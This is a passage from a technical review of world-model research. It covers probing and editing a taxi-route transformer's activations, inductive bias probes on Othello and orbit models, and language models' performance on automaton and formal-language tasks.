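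### Reopening the taxi network

Vafa and colleagues concluded from the outputs of their taxi networks that none had recovered the street map of Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the network trained on random walks, which has 48 layers with 1,600 activations each. For every intersection $v$, they averaged the activations over many visits to get $c_v$, then subtracted the overall average $\bar{c}$ to get the intersection's feature, $u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$. To decode the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this gave the correct intersection at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

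The network seems to update the taxi's position as it goes instead of recalculating it from the whole list of turns. When the experimenters removed the position information from the activations for earlier turns, decoding accuracy on rides of about 30 turns fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Keeping this information for the last six turns brought accuracy back to 91.7 per cent. Removing the information about which turns the taxi had taken had almost no effect on accuracy.

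To test whether the network uses the decoded position, Beckmann and colleagues edited it. They chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are each one turn from the destination but require different turns to reach it. When the taxi arrived at $X$, they changed the activations $h$ at layer 11:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X.$$

If the network uses its encoded position, it should now choose the turn that would be right at $T$. It did so in 93 per cent of 200 test cases, compared with 0 per cent without the edit and 8 per cent with the features of random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked at least once for 99.3 per cent of intersections and more than half the time for 94 per cent. The second figure is more informative because a single success could be luck.

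### Do the activations include the streets?

A map also has to show where each street leads. In one test, the experimenters put an intersection's feature into the network, fed it a legal turn, and checked which of 4,516 intersection features increased most. They replaced the rest of the ride with average activations so that the result wouldn't depend on a particular route. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

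In another test, they trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict the next intersection's feature from the activations during ordinary rides. On the quarter of starting intersections left out of training, the probes found the correct next intersection 89.2 per cent of the time, including for turns that the taxi didn't take. With shuffled answers, accuracy fell to 0.03 per cent.

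The evidence that the network represents the streets is less direct than the evidence that it represents the position. A probe can read the next intersection from the network, but only the test with inserted features edits the network's internal state. That test also gave an odd result. As a smaller taxi network trained on random walks continued to improve, its top-five score on this test fell from 59 to 32 per cent, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72 to 83 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the artificial prompt suits the later network less well because it supplies only one earlier position. They treat a high score as good evidence that the network represents the streets, but they don't treat a low score as evidence against this.

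### The goal compass

To find out how the network chooses which street a taxi should take, Beckmann and colleagues sorted positions into 16 groups by the direction of the destination. They removed differences between intersections from the activations, then averaged the activations in each group. Finally, they calculated two weighted sums of the 16 averages, one using the cosine of each group's direction as the weight and the other using the sine.

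These two sums are the axes of a plane that the researchers call the goal compass. The angle of the current activations in this plane gives the direction to the destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction over the next 12 turns, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the network still followed the streets, with at least 99.5 per cent of turns legal, but it lost most of its ability to navigate. On trips whose shortest route had between 18 and 32 turns, the share of taxis that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Removing a random plane had no such effect.

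### How a network with a map leaves the streets

The intersection features overlap. Most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions, so the more than 4,500 features cannot all be at right angles to one another. The angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, interference can make a wrong intersection's feature the most active. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features. The taxi then takes a turn that is legal at both intersections, and the record of earlier positions helps the network recover.

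More serious errors occur late in long rides. The test rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map had a median distance of 32 turns between origin and destination, compared with 9 in ordinary training rides. When Beckmann and colleagues generated similar rides, 8.5 per cent included an illegal turn. More than half of these errors occurred when the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 from its destination. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in rides like the training data meet both conditions. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by the state of the activations just before them, and measured by what proportion removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn.

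| Failure | State of the activations | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | A wrong intersection with an overlapping feature is most active | 25% | 80% |
| Silent slip | The true intersection is most active, but others still promote illegal turns | 24% | 90% |
| Full corruption | The signal is so weak that an unrelated intersection is most active | 29% | 63% |
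| Give-up slip | A feature that promotes stopping is active, and interference is high | 16% | 74% |
| Unlucky draw | Illegal turns have a total probability below 0.1% | 6% | – |

The remaining 0.5 per cent fit none of these descriptions. The shares depend on thresholds that the researchers chose, such as how much two features must overlap to count as a slip. The effects of the repairs are better evidence than the shares, because edits of the same size in random directions had much less effect.

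The same failures occur on rides with forced detours. A single forced turn didn't noticeably weaken the position signal. But with adversarial detours at three steps out of four, the taxi ended up far from its destination late in the ride. It then made an illegal turn in 25.6 per cent of rides and stopped at the wrong place in another 10.7 per cent. The detours therefore cause failures more by bringing the taxi into situations where the network stops tracking its position correctly than by exposing missing streets.

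### The reply to the compression test

Beckmann and colleagues give the same explanation for the compression failures. They examined 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection and had the same destination. They decoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, even though 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. They also point to the experiment described earlier, in which the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 as the destination moved further away.

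Length explains only part of the fall, though they describe this experiment as lengthening the continuation. The score fell from 0.70 for destinations 31 to 45 turns away to 0.17 for those more than 60 turns away, while the median continuation grew only from 83 turns to 85. The larger change was in the distance to the destination, which fits the finding that the position signal weakens when a taxi is still far away late in a ride.

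The decoding result is not conclusive, because the decoder assigns each set of activations to the nearest intersection and can give two routes the same label even if their activations differ in ways that affect later turns. Kolen's objection to dividing activations into regions also applies here. The high scores for nearby destinations are better evidence that the network treats the two routes alike, because they come from the network's own predictions over dozens of turns.

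As a final test, the researchers strengthened the correct position by adding the true intersection's feature at layer 11 after every turn.

| Test | Without the added signal | With it | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

A weak position signal explains most of the illegal turns on ordinary test rides, but the repair removes only about a third of the compression failures. The repair also adds the same vector after both routes, which could make their predictions more alike regardless of why they disagreed. Some of the remaining failures may come from interference that the added signal doesn't remove, or from legal turns whose probability falls just below the acceptance threshold. Others may be real differences in how the network treats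 two routes to the same place. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

### The networks trained on shortest routes

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same internal tests on the other two taxi networks, and the results largely support the original verdict on them.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, random street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
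| Intersections where the position edit usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersections found by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose feature gives exactly the legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering with the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

Both networks trained on shortest routes can track direction, which helps explain how they plan familiar trips so well, but their activations contain only parts of the street map.

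The low figures in the first row depend partly on the decoding method. In a separate experiment on the network trained on the true shortest routes, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3 per cent of the time, while the method based on averages did so 53.9 per cent of the time. The probe's result is close to the 91 per cent that Vafa and colleagues reported. But when the experimenters used the probe's directions to move the taxi's encoded position, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in only 20.5 per cent of cases, compared with 35.5 per cent when they used the averages.

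## Testing whether the learned structure carries over to new tasks

A network can track the state while predicting the next token, yet not use that state when it learns a new task. Someone who knows the corridor and is told that a bell rings at positions 2 and 5 can work out whether it rings after any walk. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues tested whether sequence models extrapolate this way. They call their method an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes in the previous section, it doesn't read activations.

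### Random labels for states

The probe measures whether a learner extends the label of one walk to every other walk that ends at the same place, as it will if its inductive bias is towards position.

1. Give each state a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Sample 100 sequences and label each one according to its state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on these examples, which means training it further, and record the labels it predicts for a fixed set of other sequences.
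4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned models.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences across all 100 models.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state after sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label that the model predicts after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are probabilities over random datasets and random pairs of sequences:

$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

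$$\text{distinguishing state} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

A perfect learner scores 1 on the first probability but 0.5 on the second, because two different states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The natural way is to double the first probability and subtract 1, and to double the second.

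For example, suppose the test sequences are SR, which ends at position 2, and RR and RSR, which both end at position 3. The table shows four datasets, one for each combination of labels the two positions can have, and the predictions of three imaginary learners for SR, RR and RSR, in that order. The second learner gives a sequence the label of position 2 if it contains an S, and the label of position 3 otherwise. The third can't distinguish positions that have the same legal next tokens, so it gives all three sequences the label of position 2.

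| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Learner that uses position | Learner that looks for an S | Learner that uses legal next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| Rescaled score for respecting state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rescaled score for distinguishing state | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two scores have to be read together, as with the compression and distinction tests, because a learner that always answers 0 gets a perfect score for respecting state, and one that guesses at random for every sequence gets a perfect score for distinguishing state.

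### Results for the corridor and Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested five architectures. In each cell, the first score is for a network that started fine-tuning from random weights, and the second is for one pretrained to predict the next token.

| Architecture | Corridor: respecting | Corridor: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
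| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

In the corridor with five positions, pretraining made every architecture more likely to give the same label to walks that end at the same position. The transformer still did worst. If the rescaling is the one described above, the transformer gave two such walks the same label about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the LSTM and 50 per cent for coin flips. Scores fell as the number of positions rose from two to five.

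In Othello, the pretrained transformer respected state no more than the untrained one did, and distinguished states less. This test covers only the start of the game. Random games that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could do well just by recognising reordered moves. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues chose one board and used 210 openings that lead to it, all made of the same ten moves.

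The low score for distinguishing boards is weaker evidence than it seems that the network lacks an accurate board. The random labels of two boards that differ by one disc are unrelated, but a network that encodes the board tile by tile would tend to give both boards the same label, so it could score badly even if its encoding were accurate. This does not explain the low score for respecting state, because a learner that used only the board would always give the same label to sequences that reach the same board.

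Both scores also depend on how many labels the model receives. When the number of examples increased from 10 to 500, the pretrained transformer's score for respecting state fell from 0.862 to 0.578, while its score for distinguishing state rose from 0.363 to 0.853.

### Do the scores predict success on new tasks?

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello models on three questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. Pretraining helped every architecture on all three. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent on the first question, from 85.5 to 96.5 on the second and from 96.7 to 99.6 on the third. The transformer had therefore learned something useful from predicting moves, although the probe had found no improvement.

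The researchers combined the two probe scores by dividing the score for respecting state by 1 minus the score for distinguishing it. They report correlations with accuracy of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960 on the three tasks, and conclude that models with better inductive bias transfer better. But they describe these correlations as unsigned, and recalculating them from the published scores shows that all three are negative, meaning that models with a higher combined score tended to do worse on the new tasks.

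Most of this comes from the untrained RNN. Its predictions were close to random, so its score for distinguishing state was 0.990. Dividing by 0.010 gives it a combined score of about 23, while no other model exceeds 5. It was also the least accurate model on two of the three tasks and within 0.1 percentage points of the least accurate on the other. Without it, the correlation on the third task is about −0.43, from only nine models. These results don't support the claim that the probe predicts transfer, and they show that a model with near-random predictions can get a high combined score.

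### Boards with the same legal moves

Separating states that allow the same next tokens does little to help a model predict the next token. Vafa and colleagues therefore suggest that models trained on next-token prediction group such states together when they learn a new task. To test this, they split the score for distinguishing states into two, one for pairs of states with the same legal next tokens and one for pairs with different ones.

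| Model | Corridor: same tokens | Corridor: different tokens | Othello: same moves | Othello: different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |

The gap is in the predicted direction in all five architectures, and the researchers report that it is statistically significant in each. But it is far smaller than complete grouping would produce. A learner that treated positions 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor as one state would score 0 in the first column and 1 in the second.

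Grouping also can't explain the low overall scores in Othello. Pairs of boards with identical legal moves are so rare that leaving them out raises the transformer's score only from 0.624 to 0.625. Most of the pairs it fails to distinguish have different legal moves.

For their other evidence, Vafa and colleagues took models trained on a million games and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. Even when the Mamba models got some tiles wrong, the legal moves on the predicted board often matched those on the true one. They conclude that the models recover "enough of" the board to calculate legal moves. But some wrong tiles would leave the legal moves unchanged by chance, and changing the same number of tiles at random would show how often that happens. Grouping states by their legal moves can even be useful, as the taxi network showed, because confusing two states with the same legal moves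 often does no harm.

### Planetary orbits

A planet's position and velocity vary continuously, so a finite automaton can't describe its motion exactly, but simple laws still determine what comes next. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that can predict orbits has learned anything like Newton's law:

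$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and turned them into 20 billion tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Planets move only a short way between observations, so a baseline that repeats the last position is a better comparison. The transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's.

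In this test the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. With continuous states and labels, the probe can no longer ask whether two states are the same. The researchers instead fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets, whose labels were linear functions of the state, and measured how far apart its predictions for two inputs were on average:

$$d(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x) - \hat m_D(x'))^2\big].$$

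They compared these distances with those of an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. The two sets of distances matched poorly. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. Given 1 per cent of the forces on the planets of our solar system as labels, it predicted the force vectors badly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions.

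| Sample | Formula for the predicted force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\Big/\left(\frac{1}{r} + m_2\right)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law in every sample of the oracle's predictions, so the method can recover the law when the predictions follow it.

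Vafa and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that it uses several laws of its own. They write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the five samples are different sets of 1,000 points from the same fine-tuned model. If the model's errors follow no simple formula, the search will fit different noise each time.

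The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. A planet barely moves its star, so the recorded positions reveal little about the planet's mass. The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the transformer two force values from every test orbit, after which only the distance should matter. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, whose motions reveal more about their masses. Its predictions gave $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which correctly falls with distance but is still the wrong law.

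In a smaller test without fine-tuning, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, but not what the values represented. Their predictions of the force at the remaining positions were mostly poor.

### Helping a transformer find the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that three features of the original set-up prevented the transformer from learning Newtonian mechanics. The first was the use of tokens to represent intervals of coordinate values. Tokens for neighbouring intervals start with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn from data which intervals are close together. In the released orbit model, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its token's vector with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and circular orbits broke up into four blurred clusters.

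Continuous coordinates avoid this problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the coordinates' worse performance to small errors that build up as the model predicts from its own earlier predictions. They added random noise to the past positions during training to teach the model to cope with such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than tokens at every training set size tested.

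The third feature was the length of the context. When the time step $\Delta t$ is short, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{F_t}{m}.$$

A network given only the last two positions has to compute the force divided by the planet's mass to predict the next one, while a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes detected this difference in the activations.

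| Positions the network can see | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with longer contexts made more accurate forecasts, so training on prediction alone would favour the ellipse.

These results show that an ordinary transformer can represent the force when its inputs and context suit the problem. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and didn't fine-tune the networks on new tasks, so the results don't establish that such a transformer would pass the original test. Their problem was also easier because every planet orbited a star of the same mass, which meant the force per unit mass depended only on the planet's current position.

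The "Keplerian" network may have the right state in different coordinates, much as OthelloGPT stores discs as "mine" and "yours". If the star's mass is fixed, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the planet's position and velocity, and therefore its future motion. The orbit probe is sensitive to the choice of coordinates because its labels are linear functions of masses, positions and velocities. A network that stored the ellipse would have to learn a more complicated function from the same 100 examples.

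### Does fine-tuning measure what the model learned?

The result of fine-tuning depends on the pretrained weights, the number of labels, the learning rate and how training changes the weights. Vafa and colleagues deliberately include all of these factors. They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that turns a dataset into predictions, so the probe measures how the whole algorithm learns. This is what matters to someone who plans to fine-tune the model, but it is a less direct measure of what the network learned in pretraining.

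Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits and compared several changes to the usual method. Some networks also learned to output angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. Others predicted changes in a planet's position relative to its star, with or without a "temporal" objective that trained them to predict how their own activations would change as the planet moved. A "pairwise" version included a small network that calculated each body's next movement from its distance and motion relative to the others.

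The researchers then gave each network 25 force labels for each of 16 orbits and fine-tuned all its weights. In a separate test on other orbits, they left the weights unchanged and trained only a linear readout to predict acceleration. The last two columns give the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Network | Forecast error (AU²) | Force direction after fine-tuning | Acceleration direction, weights unchanged |
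|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 1.076 | 0.337 | – |
| With angular momentum | 0.144 | 0.363 | – |
| Relative positions | 0.203 | 0.373 | 0.219 |
| Relative positions, temporal | 0.140 | 0.544 | 0.212 |
| Pairwise | 0.063 | 0.246 | 0.192 |
| Pairwise, temporal | 0.144 | 0.285 | 0.200 |

The network with the most accurate forecasts was the worst of the six at learning force directions, so better prediction doesn't reliably lead to better transfer. For networks that use relative positions, the temporal objective improved the direction score by 0.17 in the transfer test with fine-tuning but made almost no difference in the test with fixed weights. The objective may have made these networks easier to retrain without making the acceleration easier to read from them.

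The fine-tuning results come from one pretrained network of each kind, so another training run could change the ranking. The test was also severe, with a star about 100 times heavier than any in the training data.

Fine-tuning can also teach a network a much cruder rule than the intended one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* used only 100 examples per dataset, and if 60 of them have the label 1, a model can lower its loss by favouring 1 for every input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning language models on narrow sets of text added nearly the same shift to their activations for every input. In two of the three models tested, removing the shift improved predictions on ordinary text, which suggests that it was a form of overfitting. A constant shift in the Othello models would raise the score for respecting state and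 lower the score for distinguishing it. The transformer's scores with only 10 labels, 0.862 and 0.363, fit that pattern but don't prove that a shift caused it.

A tester could separate these explanations by running the probe three ways on the same labels: with a linear readout on fixed activations, with full fine-tuning, and with full fine-tuning of a network that had learned the state explicitly. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) took a step towards the third by training transformers to represent the state of a Rubik's cube. Probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from these networks than from networks that had only learned to solve it. Replacing the encoded state with a different one also changed these networks' moves more reliably, so they seemed to depend more on the state.

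### One network, two sets of rules

Another way to study reuse is to train one network on two related games from the start. Chawla and colleagues trained each transformer on equal numbers of games from ordinary Othello and one of their variants. The games were not labeled, so the network had to infer from the moves which one was being played. Every network predicted legal moves almost perfectly in both of its games.

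The networks mostly shared one representation of the board. For the variant that flips only the outermost trapped discs, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Editing one game's board with directions learned from the other worked nearly as well as using that game's own directions. For the variant with scrambled tokens, the similarity was only 0.03 at first but rose to 0.98 after a single rotation of the activations. This is well above chance, since random directions reach 0.68 after the best rotation. When the researchers fed ordinary games to the network and applied a rotation of this kind partway through, the network predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly.

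Sharing a board becomes a problem when the same moves produce different boards in the two games. Let $V(s,g)$ be the set of legal moves after sequence $s$ in game $g$. The best prediction for a move $x$ combines both games:

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[x \in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|}.$$

If the two games are equally likely, and the first has ten legal moves and the second has eight, a move that is legal in both should get a probability of $0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.1125$. A move that is legal only in the first should get 0.05.

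In the network trained on ordinary Othello and the outermost-disc variant, Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit that handles conflicts between the two games. Part of layer 4 marks the tiles that differ between the two boards, and a single attention head in layer 5 passes this information on. When a sequence fitted both games, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48 per cent of the probability that the network assigned to moves legal in just one game. Editing the circuit in one direction raised this share to 68 per cent, and editing it in the other lowered it to 1 per cent. Switching the circuit off reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, so an ordinary legality test would barely detect the damage.

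The network behaved differently when the second game was the one in which trapped discs disappear. That game has a different starting position and different rules for legal moves, so few of its sequences are also legal in Othello. Of 20 million random games, only about 19 would still fit both after ten moves. On sequences that fit both games, a probe read the Othello board with about 99 per cent accuracy but the variant's board with only 67 per cent, because the network mainly tracked the more likely game. Editing layer 2 towards the variant raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77 per cent, so the network had not lost the ability to track it.

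These experiments show that a transformer can reuse structure when it learns both games together. They don't show whether a network trained on Othello alone would reuse its board representation when later learning a variant from a few examples. Chawla and colleagues tested only one size of network, with two games at a time in equal proportions. With rarer variants, keeping a second board representation might help the network less, as when few sequences fitted both games.

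## Testing pretrained language models with automata

Researchers trained most of the networks in the earlier sections on strings from the rule system they wanted to test. A large language model is trained on general text instead, so it has to read the rules in the prompt or work them out from examples. Its training text may include the test problems. The model may also reason at length before it answers, or write a program that solves the problem.

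A tester can ask a language model to execute an automaton, construct one from a description, or infer one from example strings. The tester can also ask the model what is possible in various states and check whether its answers are consistent.

### Seating puzzles

To test consistency, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people, A, B and C, in three seats. Each token is a whole statement, such as "A is in seat 1". The state is the set of seating arrangements that are still possible, and a statement is legal if it fits at least one of them. For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" each leave only the arrangements BAC and CAB, so the same statements are legal after either one.

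The researchers asked each model to reason step by step and say whether a further statement was possible. For the compression test, they wrote two lists of statements that lead to the same state and asked about up to five further statements after each list. The model failed on a pair of lists if its answers differed for any of these further statements. They also gave the models ordinary puzzles, in which the statements determine the whole seating. These are the 2024 results for five of the eight models.

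| Model | Ordinary puzzles | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

No model scored above 0.60 on distinction recall. Vafa and colleagues write that none exceeded 0.40 on compression, but their table lists a score of 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B).

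GPT-4 solved every ordinary puzzle but failed about four in five compression tests. Its individual judgements were more consistent than that suggests. If disagreements were independent, a score of 0.21 over five statements would mean that its two answers about a statement matched 73 per cent of the time, which is still poor, since coin flips would match half the time. Misreading the question can't easily explain the failures, because a model that always judged whether a statement must be true, instead of whether it could be, would make the same mistake after both lists and pass. Some of the disagreement may be random, which a tester could measure by asking about the same list twice. Developers have long since replaced all of these models.

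### Executing a given automaton

In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) put a complete transition table in the prompt. The states were nouns such as "cat" and the actions were adjectives such as "red", so the words' meanings gave no help. On each turn the model received an action and reported the new state. They measured both task accuracy, which requires the true state, and turn accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it follows from the model's own previous answer, even if that was wrong.

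The best Qwen model that Samiei and colleagues tested reached a task accuracy of only about 50 per cent on an automaton with four states and five actions. In smaller models, turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on, although an earlier mistake doesn't make the next transition harder to look up. Samiei and colleagues suggest that errors in the conversation lead to further errors. The growing length of the conversation could also lower accuracy, and a tester could separate the two explanations by correcting the state after every turn.

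Samiei and colleagues also compared two automata with 80 transitions each. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a task accuracy of 100 per cent with 40 states and two actions, but only about 50 per cent with two states and 40 actions. They think the model struggled to find the right rule among 40 similar ones. Their definition of task accuracy is ambiguous, which makes the lower score hard to interpret. If an answer only has to match the true state, guessing between the two states would also score 50 per cent, but if every earlier answer must be right too, the model got about 98.6 per cent of turns right.

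Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained two actions at once. It mostly recovered when the model could write out the state between them, as the theory of intermediate steps would suggest.

A model can also score well by ignoring the actions, so *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a baseline that answers every question from the initial state. The same baseline helps interpret *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tested how well language models simulate an environment. Seven models with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the right configuration in 99 to 100 per cent of cases where nothing changed but only 19 to 25 per cent of cases where something did. Their overall scores were between 39 and 43.5 per cent, which implies that nothing changed in a quarter of the cases, so a program that always copied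 the old configuration would score 25 per cent.

### More powerful machines

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests beyond finite automata. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. The levels above regular languages are context-free languages, which need a stack, context-sensitive languages, which need a tape about as long as the input, and recursively enumerable languages, which need an unlimited tape. Many of the 115 tasks require several facts about a machine's run, such as its final state and the number of steps, and an answer counts as correct only if every part is right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models from 2025.

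| Model | Regular | Context-free, deterministic | Context-free, non-deterministic | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

The table doesn't support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that performance strictly follows the hierarchy. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on regular languages, the simplest class, and GPT-5 did better on the two hardest classes than on either context-free class. Each class has fewer than 30 tasks, so one task changes a score by more than three percentage points.

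They also claim that the models understand the rules but apply them badly. As evidence, they had DeepSeek V3.1 rate the wrong answers of seven models from 1 to 5. The models averaged 3.7 to 4.4 for understanding the terminology and 3.0 to 4.0 for applying the transition rules. DeepSeek V3.1 itself solved only 12.5 per cent of the tasks, so its ratings are weak evidence of where the other models went wrong.

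Repeated sampling supports the claim somewhat better. When DeepSeek V3.1 attempted each task 32 times, at least one answer was correct for 39.1 per cent of the tasks, but its most common answer was correct for only 17.4 per cent. A model that made random slips would sometimes avoid them and answer correctly, whereas one that had misunderstood the rules would seldom be right except by luck.

Flaws in the test may cause some errors. In a published example, the machine has two different moves for the same state and symbol, and the checking program chooses between them based on the tape and the direction of earlier moves. The printed rules don't include a way to choose, so a model that follows them exactly can't work out the expected number of steps.

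### Constructing an automaton from a description

In *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026), three models had to write out a complete DFA for a language. The researchers collected 90 problems with published solutions, wrote 60 new ones by hand that combined several constraints, and generated another 120 from random automata. All three models answered 50 factual questions about automata without error. The table shows the percentage of DFAs they constructed correctly.

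| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, direct answer | 84.2 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| New, direct answer | 20.7 | 29.3 | 59.1 |
| New, step-by-step prompt | 16.7 | 23.3 | 51.9 |
| New, four construction methods | 24.1 | 54.0 | – |

Grok often ran out of time on the last prompt. Shelat and colleagues say that errors persist regardless of the prompt, but Gemini's score nearly doubled when the prompt told it to try four standard methods.

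They attribute the drop on new problems to memorisation of the published ones, but many of the new problems are also harder. One published problem asks for all strings over $a$ and $b$ whose third-to-last token is $a$. Its new counterpart requires the fourth-to-last token to be $a$ and forbids any $a$ after $bb$. The smallest DFA has 8 states for the first problem and 17 for the second. All three models solved the first and failed the second. A fairer comparison would match published and new problems by the number of states.

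The size of the drop is also uncertain, because it isn't clear how many published problems the three scores are based on. None of the scores can be based on 90 problems. For example, 84.2 per cent of 90 is 75.8, which isn't a whole number.

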